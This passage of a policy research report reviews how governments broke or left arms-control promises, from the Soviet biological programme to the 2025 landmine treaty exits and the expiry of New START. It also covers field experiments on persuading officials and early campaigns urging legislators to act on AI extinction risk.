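Even if governments agree a treaty on autonomous weapons after 2028, its supporters will have to rely on those governments to comply. A government that has promised to give up a weapon can keep making it in secret, use it and deny it, or withdraw after giving notice. The Soviet Union kept making biological weapons, Iraq and Syria used poison gas, and five European countries have left the landmine treaty since 2025.

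### The Soviet biological programme

Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons when Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, and that American and Soviet negotiators then dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971.

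The programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites, which belonged to three ministries and to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. Seven or eight factories stood ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The expansion was meant to improve on traditional strains through genetic engineering, but the stocks still consisted of those strains. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles.

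A scientist's private advice seems to have played a large part in the decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West and apparently decided that only a military purpose would bring in enough money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee, urging it to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. Former colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal.

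Some Soviet officers thought germ weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers had won with nearly the same argument in Washington, but the Soviet officers lost because Ovchinnikov had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since 1954. Ovchinnikov had the advantages that Matthew Meselson had under Nixon, including access to the leadership and a powerful insider who shared his goal, but used them to get the opposite result. The evidence is second-hand, since the decision papers are still secret and the defector who described the memo had never read it.

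Many people in the programme believed, or at least heard constantly, that the Americans were cheating too. At compulsory briefings, KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, but they didn't necessarily pass it on. Soviet military intelligence also routinely exaggerated American strength to help generals get money.

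American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. They continued after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to tell Moscow that the US still had a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

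It is unclear how much harm the deception did. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to" the huge growth of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that he did not think it had affected the decision to violate the treaty, based on his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. He also pointed out that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages. But those papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision, so the absence of any mention is weak evidence. The deception may have made it easier to believe the case that Smirnov and Ovchinnikov were already making.

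The first public sign of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military plant, but the United States had no right to inspect it. Meselson himself found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and they showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant on a single day.

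By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main laboratories, had defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to October 1989 and Zilinskas to March. In the fifteen months from May 1990, President George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and their senior officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev had let American seismologists set up instruments next to his nuclear test site, but he repeatedly denied that this programme existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it.

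This case does not fit well with Evangelista's argument that a Soviet leader could act at once if someone persuaded him. Leitenberg's explanation is that Gorbachev was at his weakest in those months, with the Soviet bloc falling apart and generals who habitually lied to him. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it, but he let the officers who had run it keep their jobs. That September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they lapsed in 1996.

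Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme. A vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory, and in 1972 the Soviet Union would probably have refused to sign a treaty that let inspectors in. But without inspections, Western governments could not follow up their suspicions about Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials who wanted a bigger programme could also accuse the Americans of cheating, and colleagues who doubted this had no trusted inspection report to cite. General Earle Wheeler had warned Nixon in 1969 that nobody could verify what an enemy had. He was right, although giving up its own biological weapons does not seem to have made the United States any less safe.

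### Poison gas in Iraq and Syria

Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using gas in war, for more than fifty years when it began attacking Iranian troops with mustard gas in 1983. The next year it became the first country known to have used a nerve agent, tabun, in battle. A team of United Nations experts confirmed the attacks in March 1984. The Security Council responded with a statement condemning the use of chemical weapons, but it did not name Iraq for another two years.

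The United States publicly criticised Iraq's use of gas in 1984 but restored diplomatic relations with it that November. American officials were more worried about an Iranian victory than about the gas, and gave Iraq intelligence that helped it fight. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, killing up to 5,000 people. The US Senate voted for sanctions, but the Reagan administration opposed them and they never became law. UN inspectors went in to destroy Iraq's chemical arsenal only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war.

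Syria got a very different response in 2013. On 21 August its forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, into Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from about 300 to more than 1,400. President Barack Obama, who had earlier called chemical weapons a red line, threatened air strikes, though the British parliament voted against joining them and Congress looked likely to refuse as well. Russia then proposed a deal to avert the strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making and owning the weapons as well as using them, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014.

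Very little of that was persuasion as this report defines it. Bashar al-Assad gave up most of his chemical arsenal because he feared American missiles. The taboo mattered earlier, since it explains why Obama had drawn a line at gas when Assad's army had already killed tens of thousands of people with conventional weapons.

The attacks continued, and in April 2014 Syrian helicopters were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns before the last of the declared chemicals had been removed. Syria did not have to surrender its chlorine because the chemical has so many industrial uses, although the convention bans using it as a weapon. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, so Syria had either kept some or made more. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack was launched. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and American,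 British and French forces struck three more sites. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019. They attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government and found that roughly nine in ten of all the attacks came after Ghouta.

Russia protected Syria at the United Nations and in 2017 vetoed the renewal of the team that had been assigning blame for chemical attacks. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, then voted to let their own inspectors assign blame. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

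Some people conclude that the norm failed, because Syria's government gassed its own citizens for five years after promising not to and stayed in power for another six. Others argue that the norm survived, because Syria always denied the attacks and other governments punished it. They can also point out that after Iraq's attacks, 149 states met in Paris in January 1989 to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol, and four years later they had a much stronger treaty. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was the last declared by any member of the convention.

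Assad's denial is weaker evidence of shame than it looks, since he had an obvious reason to lie either way. His switch from sarin to chlorine is slightly better evidence of restraint. Chlorine kills far fewer people and is easier to deny, so he may have switched to avoid provoking American missile strikes, but he had also just handed over most of his sarin. On balance, the norm seems to have changed how Assad used gas and what he said about it, without persuading him to stop. It has held well among governments that were not fighting for survival. Punishment also depended on who used the gas. Iraq was useful to Washington and Syria was not, and the taboo had not strengthened enough over the intervening 25 years to explain the whole difference in how they were punished.

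### Five exits from the landmine treaty

The governments that have left the landmine treaty did so openly. Campaigners won the treaty in 1997 partly by convincing officials that antipersonnel mines hardly mattered in war. The war in Ukraine made that harder to believe, especially after dense Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. They said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, according to *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025). Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. Before the Finnish parliament voted, defence minister Antti Häkkänen said, "Protection against the Russian threat takes priority" (Stars and Stripes, 2025). None of the votes on withdrawal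 was close.

| Country | Joined | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 66 to 14, April | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107 to 0, May | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81 to 1, June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157 to 18, June | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413 to 15 in the lower house, June | 20 February 2026 |

Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty was easy because a member has to give only six months' notice and the other members can do little except complain. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they expressed "regret" at their meeting in Geneva in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said the text was too weak. Some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines.

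The treaty doesn't let members withdraw while they are in an armed conflict. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members rejected this as unlawful. The rule was meant to stop governments from dropping their obligations just when they mattered, but it also gives any government that expects a war a good reason to leave before it starts.

Only five of the treaty's 166 members have withdrawn, but the small share is misleading because most of the others face no threat of invasion. Eight members shared a land border with Russia, including its ally Belarus. Of the other seven, five have left and Ukraine has declared the treaty suspended. Only Norway, which helped to create the treaty and has a much shorter border with Russia than Finland does, has stayed and kept to it. The treaty has therefore done very badly among the members with the most reason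 to want mines.

Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The withdrawals can't have caused that rise, because the Baltic exits took effect in the last days of the year and none of the five countries is at war. The exits are more likely to do harm by example, if governments elsewhere decide to keep humanitarian treaties only in peacetime.

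### Cluster munitions and American mines

Lithuania had already left another treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave. The government said it needed every available means of defence against Russia. Lithuania had no cluster munitions at the time, so withdrawing kept open the option of acquiring them. No other member had left the convention when the landmine withdrawals began.

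American transfers probably did more to weaken that convention than Lithuania's withdrawal did. In July 2023 President Joe Biden approved the first shipment of cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary artillery ammunition, and several more followed. The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets would fail to explode, but Congress had set a limit of one per cent for exports, which Biden had to waive. His officials defended the decision at length and called it difficult, which suggests that they recognised the norm. But Germany, a member of the convention, did not stop the shells from crossing its territory. The United States last used cluster munitions in 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), though it keeps stockpiles and the right to use them.

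In a memo dated 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025), Pete Hegseth, who heads the former Defense Department, announced that President Donald Trump had cancelled Biden's restrictions on landmines. Hegseth ordered a new policy with no geographic limits, let regional commanders authorise the use of mines in major wars or other exceptional circumstances, and stopped the destruction of usable stocks. He called mines a "force multiplier", the reverse of what Patrick Blagden and the Red Cross had concluded in 1996. He kept one older restriction, that American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves, and the mines must do so within 30 days. The memo also mentions reducing harm to civilians several times.

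In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, photographs appeared of mines scattered in a residential area near the city of Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified them as American anti-tank mines, in what seems to have been the first American use of landmines in more than twenty years. The landmine treaty bans antipersonnel mines but not anti-tank mines. The system that drops the anti-tank mines can carry both kinds, and in April Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked what American forces had used. The photographs alone don't show that the United States laid any antipersonnel mines.

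### What followed New START

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, could end without either country withdrawing because it had an expiry date. In 2021 the two governments used the only extension the treaty allowed, which made 5 February 2026 its last day.

Much of the treaty had stopped working long before then. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired he turned down an extension and called for a new and better agreement. Russian officials said they would stay within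 the old limits as long as the Americans did.

The end of the treaty did not immediately produce a larger arsenal on either side, but the two countries lost a way to check each other's warhead numbers. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads each missile carries, and both countries have missiles with room for more. If an American president is deciding whether to add warheads, his advisers will have to guess at Russian numbers that inspectors used to confirm.

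The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) contrasts such two-country treaties with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted since 1970. He attributes part of the difference to stigma, because a government considering its first bomb faces disapproval from nearly everyone, while the United States and Russia answered mainly to each other.

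### Why some promises were cheap to break

| Promise | How long it held | Under direct military threat | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Never | Not tested | Low while secret, as there were no inspections |
| Iraq, Geneva Protocol | 52 years | Failed in the war with Iran | Low until Iraq invaded Kuwait |
| Syria, Chemical Weapons Convention | About six months | Failed in the civil war | Missile strikes and lost votes, with Russian protection |
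| Five European states, landmines | 13 to 22 years | Gave way before any attack | Six months' notice and some criticism |
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | About 14 years | Gave way before any attack | Much the same |
| United States and Russia, New START | 15 years, the last three without full Russian participation | Limits outlasted the inspections | None, as the treaty had an end date |

How long a promise lasted is a poor guide to its strength. Iraq kept the Geneva Protocol for half a century without fighting a war in which gas would have helped much, then broke it within three years of starting one. The United States has kept its renunciation of biological weapons since 1969, but nobody has attacked it in a way that made them look useful, and it can rely on nuclear weapons instead. Finland and the Baltic states have no nuclear weapons of their own, and Häkkänen could reasonably tell his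 parliament that mines would help to protect a 1,300-kilometre border.

The punishment for breaking a promise also had little to do with how much harm the breach caused. Iraq killed thousands of people with gas and kept its Western support, while Ukraine, which is defending itself against an invasion, has received a formal rebuke for suspending the landmine treaty. Governments punished breaches when they already opposed the offender and when punishing it carried little risk.

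Treaties could make leaving harder, for instance by requiring several years' notice or a review by the other members. That might have slowed the 2025 exits, when the parliaments voted within about three months of the ministers' statement. But countries that expect to need the weapon have the most reason to worry about a long notice period, and they might never join. Finland stayed out of the landmine treaty until 2012, even though members could leave with six months' notice.

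## What field experiments on politicians and officials measured

A historian who says that scientists persuaded Nixon, or that campaigners persuaded France to give up landmines, has to guess what would have happened without them. There are hundreds or thousands of mayors, city officials and state legislators, so researchers can brief some of them and see whether they act differently from the rest.

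A lobbyist tends to visit legislators who already half agree with her, so they will vote her way more often than others even if her visits achieve nothing. To avoid this problem, the researchers choose at random whom to brief. The briefed and unbriefed groups will then on average be alike in party, experience and everything else, including things nobody recorded, so the unbriefed group shows roughly what the briefed group would have done without the briefing. Chance can still make the groups differ, especially if they are small.

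Field experiments don't suit decisions about weapons. The United States had only one president in 1969, so there could be no control group of unbriefed presidents. There is also an ethical problem, because an experiment that changes a law affects people who never agreed to take part. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) says he limited his experiments in an American state legislature to bipartisan, broadly supported issues for this reason. The survey experiments on nuclear use avoided the problem by randomising details of an invented story, but nobody had to act on the answers. Trials with real decisions have covered matters such as tax letters, veterans' benefits and student aid.

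### Whether officials change their minds

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 764 municipal officials in Brazil, most of them mayors. The officials first estimated how well a programme for young children would work in their own town. They could then buy the result of a real trial of such a programme with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of the officials didn't change theirs at all.

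The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than Bayes' rule would suggest. One study had about eleven times as many participants as another, so under the researchers' simplified assumptions, it should have received about eleven times as much weight relative to an official's earlier belief. Officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw hypothetical results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too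 little attention to the margin of error. Together, these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a perfect Bayesian would, with 31 per cent less uncertainty.

The policymakers knew less about the programmes than the researchers and started out more confident, but they were not noticeably worse at learning from new evidence. If policymakers also prefer good news about weapons, scientists who bring warnings start at a disadvantage. But Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among the Brazilian officials they studied and did not find it.

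### From a changed belief to a changed policy

Both of those tests measured beliefs within minutes. Hjort and colleagues also ran a longer experiment to see what mayors did. At a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016, they invited 881 randomly chosen mayors, but not another 937, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A simple letter of this kind had raised tax compliance by 10 per cent in Peru. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Interviewers who did not know which towns' mayors had been invited telephoned officials 15 to 24 months later.

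The mayors who came were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so a comparison between them would confuse the effect of the session with the effects of age and schooling. The researchers instead compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who never came. An invitation raised the use of reminders by roughly 3.9 percentage points. If it worked only by getting 38 per cent of mayors into the room, attending the session raised the use of reminders by about:

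3.9 / 0.38 ≈ 10.3 points

In the uninvited group, 32 per cent of towns used reminders. The estimated effect had a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from zero to about 20 points.

This is direct evidence that a single talk can change what governments do. Brazilian mayors also hold considerable power individually, so they resemble presidents more than legislators do. But Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy and uncontroversial. They also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well.

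An effect of this size would be very hard to see in a single historical case. Out of 100 mayors who attended, about 42 would send reminders, and 32 of them would have done so anyway. A historian who studied only those 42 would find that all of them had heard the argument before acting. If she concluded that the session had made the difference, she would be wrong about three quarters of them.

American cities often failed to act on evidence they had helped produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up on 73 trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they deal with the public. Most of the trials tested the wording of a letter or an email. The cities had helped design the messages and had already approved them, yet they kept using the new version after only 27 per cent of the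 trials.

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had clearly worked and 25 per cent of those that had done worse than the alternative. Whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial mattered far more. Cities that had been doing so adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases, compared with only 6 of 52 cases where the city had to set up a new mailing.

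DellaVigna and colleagues did not randomise whether a city already had a mailing, so other differences between the projects could explain part of the gap. But they found the same gap between projects within a single city, and they attributed it mainly to organisational inertia. When they asked city employees and policymakers what would help most, a key answer was for leaders to make adoption a priority, while stronger evidence ranked near the bottom. Inertia had similarly kept the American germ weapons programme going until Nixon's review.

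### The same briefing from two different people

Zelizer's first experiment took place in a state where none of the 737 groups registered to lobby represented veterans. He worked as an intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, and he met 76 members of the lower house one at a time to brief them on pending bills. He briefed each legislator on four of sixteen bills, chosen at random, so he could compare how the same legislator treated bills with and without a briefing.

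Legislators cosponsored, or publicly signed up to support, 8.1 per cent of the bills they were not briefed on and 13.5 per cent of those they were. After adjusting for differences between bills and legislators, the increase was 5 percentage points. It was largest among legislators already politically inclined to support a bill, so the briefings moved the two sides further apart.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing criticised the bill. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, and 93 per cent of legislators who had not heard about the error voted for the bill. Support was 17 points lower among those who had heard about it. This is only one bill, but it suggests that legislators were responding to what Zelizer told them and not just to the attention.

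Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. In a southern state legislature in 2016, a staffer and an outside advocate gave the same information about veterans' bills to different, randomly chosen legislators. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once interned there and knew the legislature well, and he met 22 of his 24 legislators in person. After adjusting for which bills the staffer was randomly assigned, the researchers found that his briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect.

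Camp and colleagues think that legislators trusted the nonpartisan staffer more than the advocate. That is plausible, and it fits the fate of the Franck Report, which lost to the advice of scientists whom the secretary of war had appointed. But the staffer and the advocate each saw only about two dozen legislators. The staffer had also given the briefings in the previous year's experiment, so he was presumably Zelizer, and his skill or enthusiasm for the project may partly explain his success.

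In three more trials in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent research to about 200 legislators in each trial and asked them to tweet their support for education spending. The research made no measurable difference. These trials are weaker evidence that lobbying fails, because hardly any legislators tweeted about the spending, and in the last trial none did in either group. Lobbyists may also have more influence earlier, when legislators are still drafting a bill or deciding which bills to take up.

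### Calls from voters and meetings with donors

Legislators seem more responsive to the people who elect them. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a 2009 trial by Daniel Bergan in New Hampshire. Volunteers sent randomly chosen legislators an average of about three messages each about a bill, which raised the share who voted for it by 20 points. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports a later trial in Michigan, where legislators who got at least one phone call from a constituent were 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support a bill.

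These calls may have worked by pressure instead of persuasion, since a call also shows a legislator that voters are watching. But pressure should work best in marginal seats, and Bergan found that the effect did not depend on how competitive the district was. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran an experiment in New Mexico, according to an abstract quoted in Washington Monthly. They gave half the legislators poll results from their own districts on the governor's spending proposals, and those legislators voted more in line with their constituents than the other half did. The polls gave them information about voters' opinions, not about the spending itself, so a campaign that wins over the public may also need to make sure that legislators know it.

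Camp and colleagues describe two other trials involving lobbyists. In one, by Yan, calls from an interest group's staff did not change legislators' votes, but calls from constituents may have. In the other, by Grose and colleagues, lobbying legislative staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff to dinner.

Persuaders also have to get a meeting. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but the request called them "local campaign donors" in a random third of cases and "local constituents" in the rest. Kalla and Broockman, in *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, report that 12.5 per cent of the offices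 that heard about donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others.

The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain because it rests on 8 offices out of 64 and 3 out of 127. The shares of offices that offered a meeting with anyone at all were much closer, at 48 and 43 per cent. Kalla and Broockman measured access, not votes, and access does not guarantee influence, as Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt showed.

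### When somebody is lobbying on the other side

Only one of the sixteen bills in Zelizer's first experiment was contested on the House floor. That bill was the one with the drafting error, and powerful lobbyists had also opposed it. The best evidence on contested issues comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington, identified 2,221 major players and followed the issues for four years, according to the magazine UNC Endeavors. They chose their 98 issues at random, so the sample fairly represents what lobbyists work on. But they did not control who lobbied or how hard, so the study can't isolate the effect of lobbying as a trial can.

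About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. Money may still matter, because both sides often had large resources, as the Progressive Policy Institute points out. At least two sides were active on 82 of the 98 issues, and equally rich opponents may cancel each other out.

Existing policy had a strong advantage. According to a Cato Institute review, policymakers have limited attention and hear far more demands for change than they can act on, so a policy's defenders often don't need to respond to a challenge. Persistence helped, since policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. When policy did change, the change tended to be large. Meselson's experience with germ weapons fits this pattern.

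The advantage of existing policy can also help people who want restraint if restraint is already the policy, as Dulles found when he tried to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary. The same advantage hinders campaigners against autonomous weapons, who need governments to agree on something new.

### Why some trials found an effect and others didn't

| Trial | What the persuaders did | What the researchers counted | Effect in percentage points |
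|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues, Brazil | Presented research to mayors | Towns using tax reminders | About 10 |
| Zelizer, state legislature | Staff briefings | Bills cosponsored | About 5 |
| Camp and colleagues, southern state | Staff briefings | Bills cosponsored | About 4 |
| Camp and colleagues, southern state | An advocate's briefings | Bills cosponsored | None detected |
| Camp and colleagues, northern state, three trials | Research sent by people lobbying for colleges | Supportive tweets | None detected |
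| Bergan, Michigan | Phone calls from constituents | Votes for a bill | About 12 |
| Kalla and Broockman, Congress | Said that visitors were donors | Meetings with the member or chief of staff | About 10 |

Most of the successful trials tested requests that were easy and low-risk to grant. A mayor can send a reminder letter without making an enemy, and a legislator who cosponsors a bill for veterans gives up very little. Ease can't be the whole explanation, because posting a tweet is even easier, and the people lobbying for colleges got almost no tweets from legislators. Legislators may have seen no reason to do a favour for somebody who sent an email.

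Most of the topics were also obscure. A legislator who has never thought about scholarship rules for military cadets may learn something from a ten-minute conversation. She has probably heard the main arguments about a missile programme or a war many times, and has taken a public position that would be embarrassing to change. None of these trials tested briefings on such familiar issues, so their results probably overstate how well those briefings would work.

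Camp and colleagues give a more general reason to expect small effects. Party leaders, reporters, donors, voters and lobbyists all try to influence the same legislators. If each of them reliably moved votes by 10 points, legislators would constantly change sides. So most appeals, including many that nobody has studied, must usually fail. Because legislators face so many other influences, a group that briefs them about AI can't tell how many it persuaded just by counting how many later support its position. It also needs to know what similar legislators did without a briefing.

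### How many votes a briefing is worth

A legislature passes a bill by counting votes, so a small effect on each member can have a large effect on the result, or none. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes and has 45 certain ones. Twenty members are undecided, each with a 0.2 chance of voting yes, and everyone else will vote no. The bill needs at least six of the twenty. If they decide independently of one another, the chance that exactly k of them vote yes is:

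C(20, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of twenty. Summing over k from 6 to 20 gives the bill about a 20 per cent chance of passing. If briefings raise each member's chance of voting yes from 0.2 to 0.3, the same sum gives about 58 per cent. The expected number of yes votes among the twenty rises only from four to six, but the bill needs six to pass. An increase of 4 percentage points, about what the staffer achieved in 2016, would raise the bill's chance to 34 per cent if briefings affected votes as much as they affected cosponsorship.

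If the bill had only 30 certain votes, the briefings could not pass it, because winning over all 20 undecided members would bring it to only 50 votes, one too few.

Zelizer (2019) argues in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that many legislators do not take positions independently. In his experiments, an unbriefed legislator who shared an office with a briefed one often adopted the same position. The effect on these officemates was nearly 80 per cent as large as the effect of a briefing. A campaigner who persuades one member may therefore also raise the chance of winning an officemate's vote without meeting the officemate.

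Party discipline is an extreme form of this link. Suppose all twenty undecided members vote as their party leader tells them, and a briefing raises the leader's chance of saying yes from 0.2 to 0.3.

| Certain votes | If the twenty decide independently | If the twenty follow one leader |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | From 20% to 58% | From 20% to 30% |
| 35 | Practically zero either way | From 20% to 30% |
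| 30 | Zero either way | Zero either way |

Party discipline makes the briefings worth much less when the bill is close to passing, because campaigners have to win all twenty legislators at once instead of just six. But it gives a bill with 35 certain votes a chance that it would otherwise lack. It also makes nineteen of the twenty briefings pointless, so campaigners have to persuade the party's leader, much as scientists had to reach Gorbachev.

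Some votes on nuclear weapons were close enough that a few members could have changed the result. The clearest case is from 1969, when the Senate approved missile defence by one vote. In 1983 the House voted to fund the MX missile by a wider margin, but opponents could have reversed the result by persuading 27 members to switch sides.

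## Campaigns to persuade legislators and governments about AI

People who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity have tried several of the routes described so far, including expert statements, private briefings and draft laws. They first got a broad hearing on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

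The statement did not ask for a law, a treaty or even a meeting. That made it easy to sign but left politicians free to decide what making the prevention of extinction a priority would involve.

### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met the heads of the same three companies a few days earlier. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, and in a speech that October he quoted the extinction statement when explaining the risks. At Bletchley Park on 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of possible "catastrophic" harm. The declaration did not specifically address extinction or superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks). lgonza's evaluation of a later campaign, *How effective is ControlAI's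 parliamentary outreach*, also points out that members of governments signed it, not legislators.

The timing and Sunak's use of the experts' own words make a fairly good case that the experts persuaded him. But a public speech is weak evidence of his private reasons, and he also wanted Britain to attract AI companies. In the same speech he said the government would not rush to regulate. The experts probably helped put extinction on the agenda of a summit that he had other reasons to hold.

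The most durable result was the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models with the companies' cooperation. In February 2025 a new British government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The same month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of another summit, in Paris.

### Counter-lobbying in Washington

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who had studied computer science, was the only sitting legislator from any country whom lgonza found among the signatories of the 2023 statement. He had already written in a newspaper that AI freaked him out. But in May 2024, Politico reported that Lieu was not convinced Congress needed to crack down on the most advanced models and wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

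Politico reported that lobbyists for companies including IBM, Meta and Nvidia told members of Congress that talk of catastrophe was overblown and that requiring licences for advanced AI would protect the market leaders from competition. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who led the House task force on AI with Lieu, had been talking to IBM and its allies for months. He opposed licensing and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers.

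Obernolte is a poor example of a legislator who changed his mind. In March 2023, more than a year earlier, he had told The New York Times how much time he spent explaining to colleagues that evil robots were not the main danger. The lobbyists may have helped him win over other members, but they did not give him that view. Lieu does seem to have changed his position. But he had signed a sentence that contained no demands, and he could reasonably want to hear about a specific threat before voting for a law, whether or not lobbyists had influenced him.

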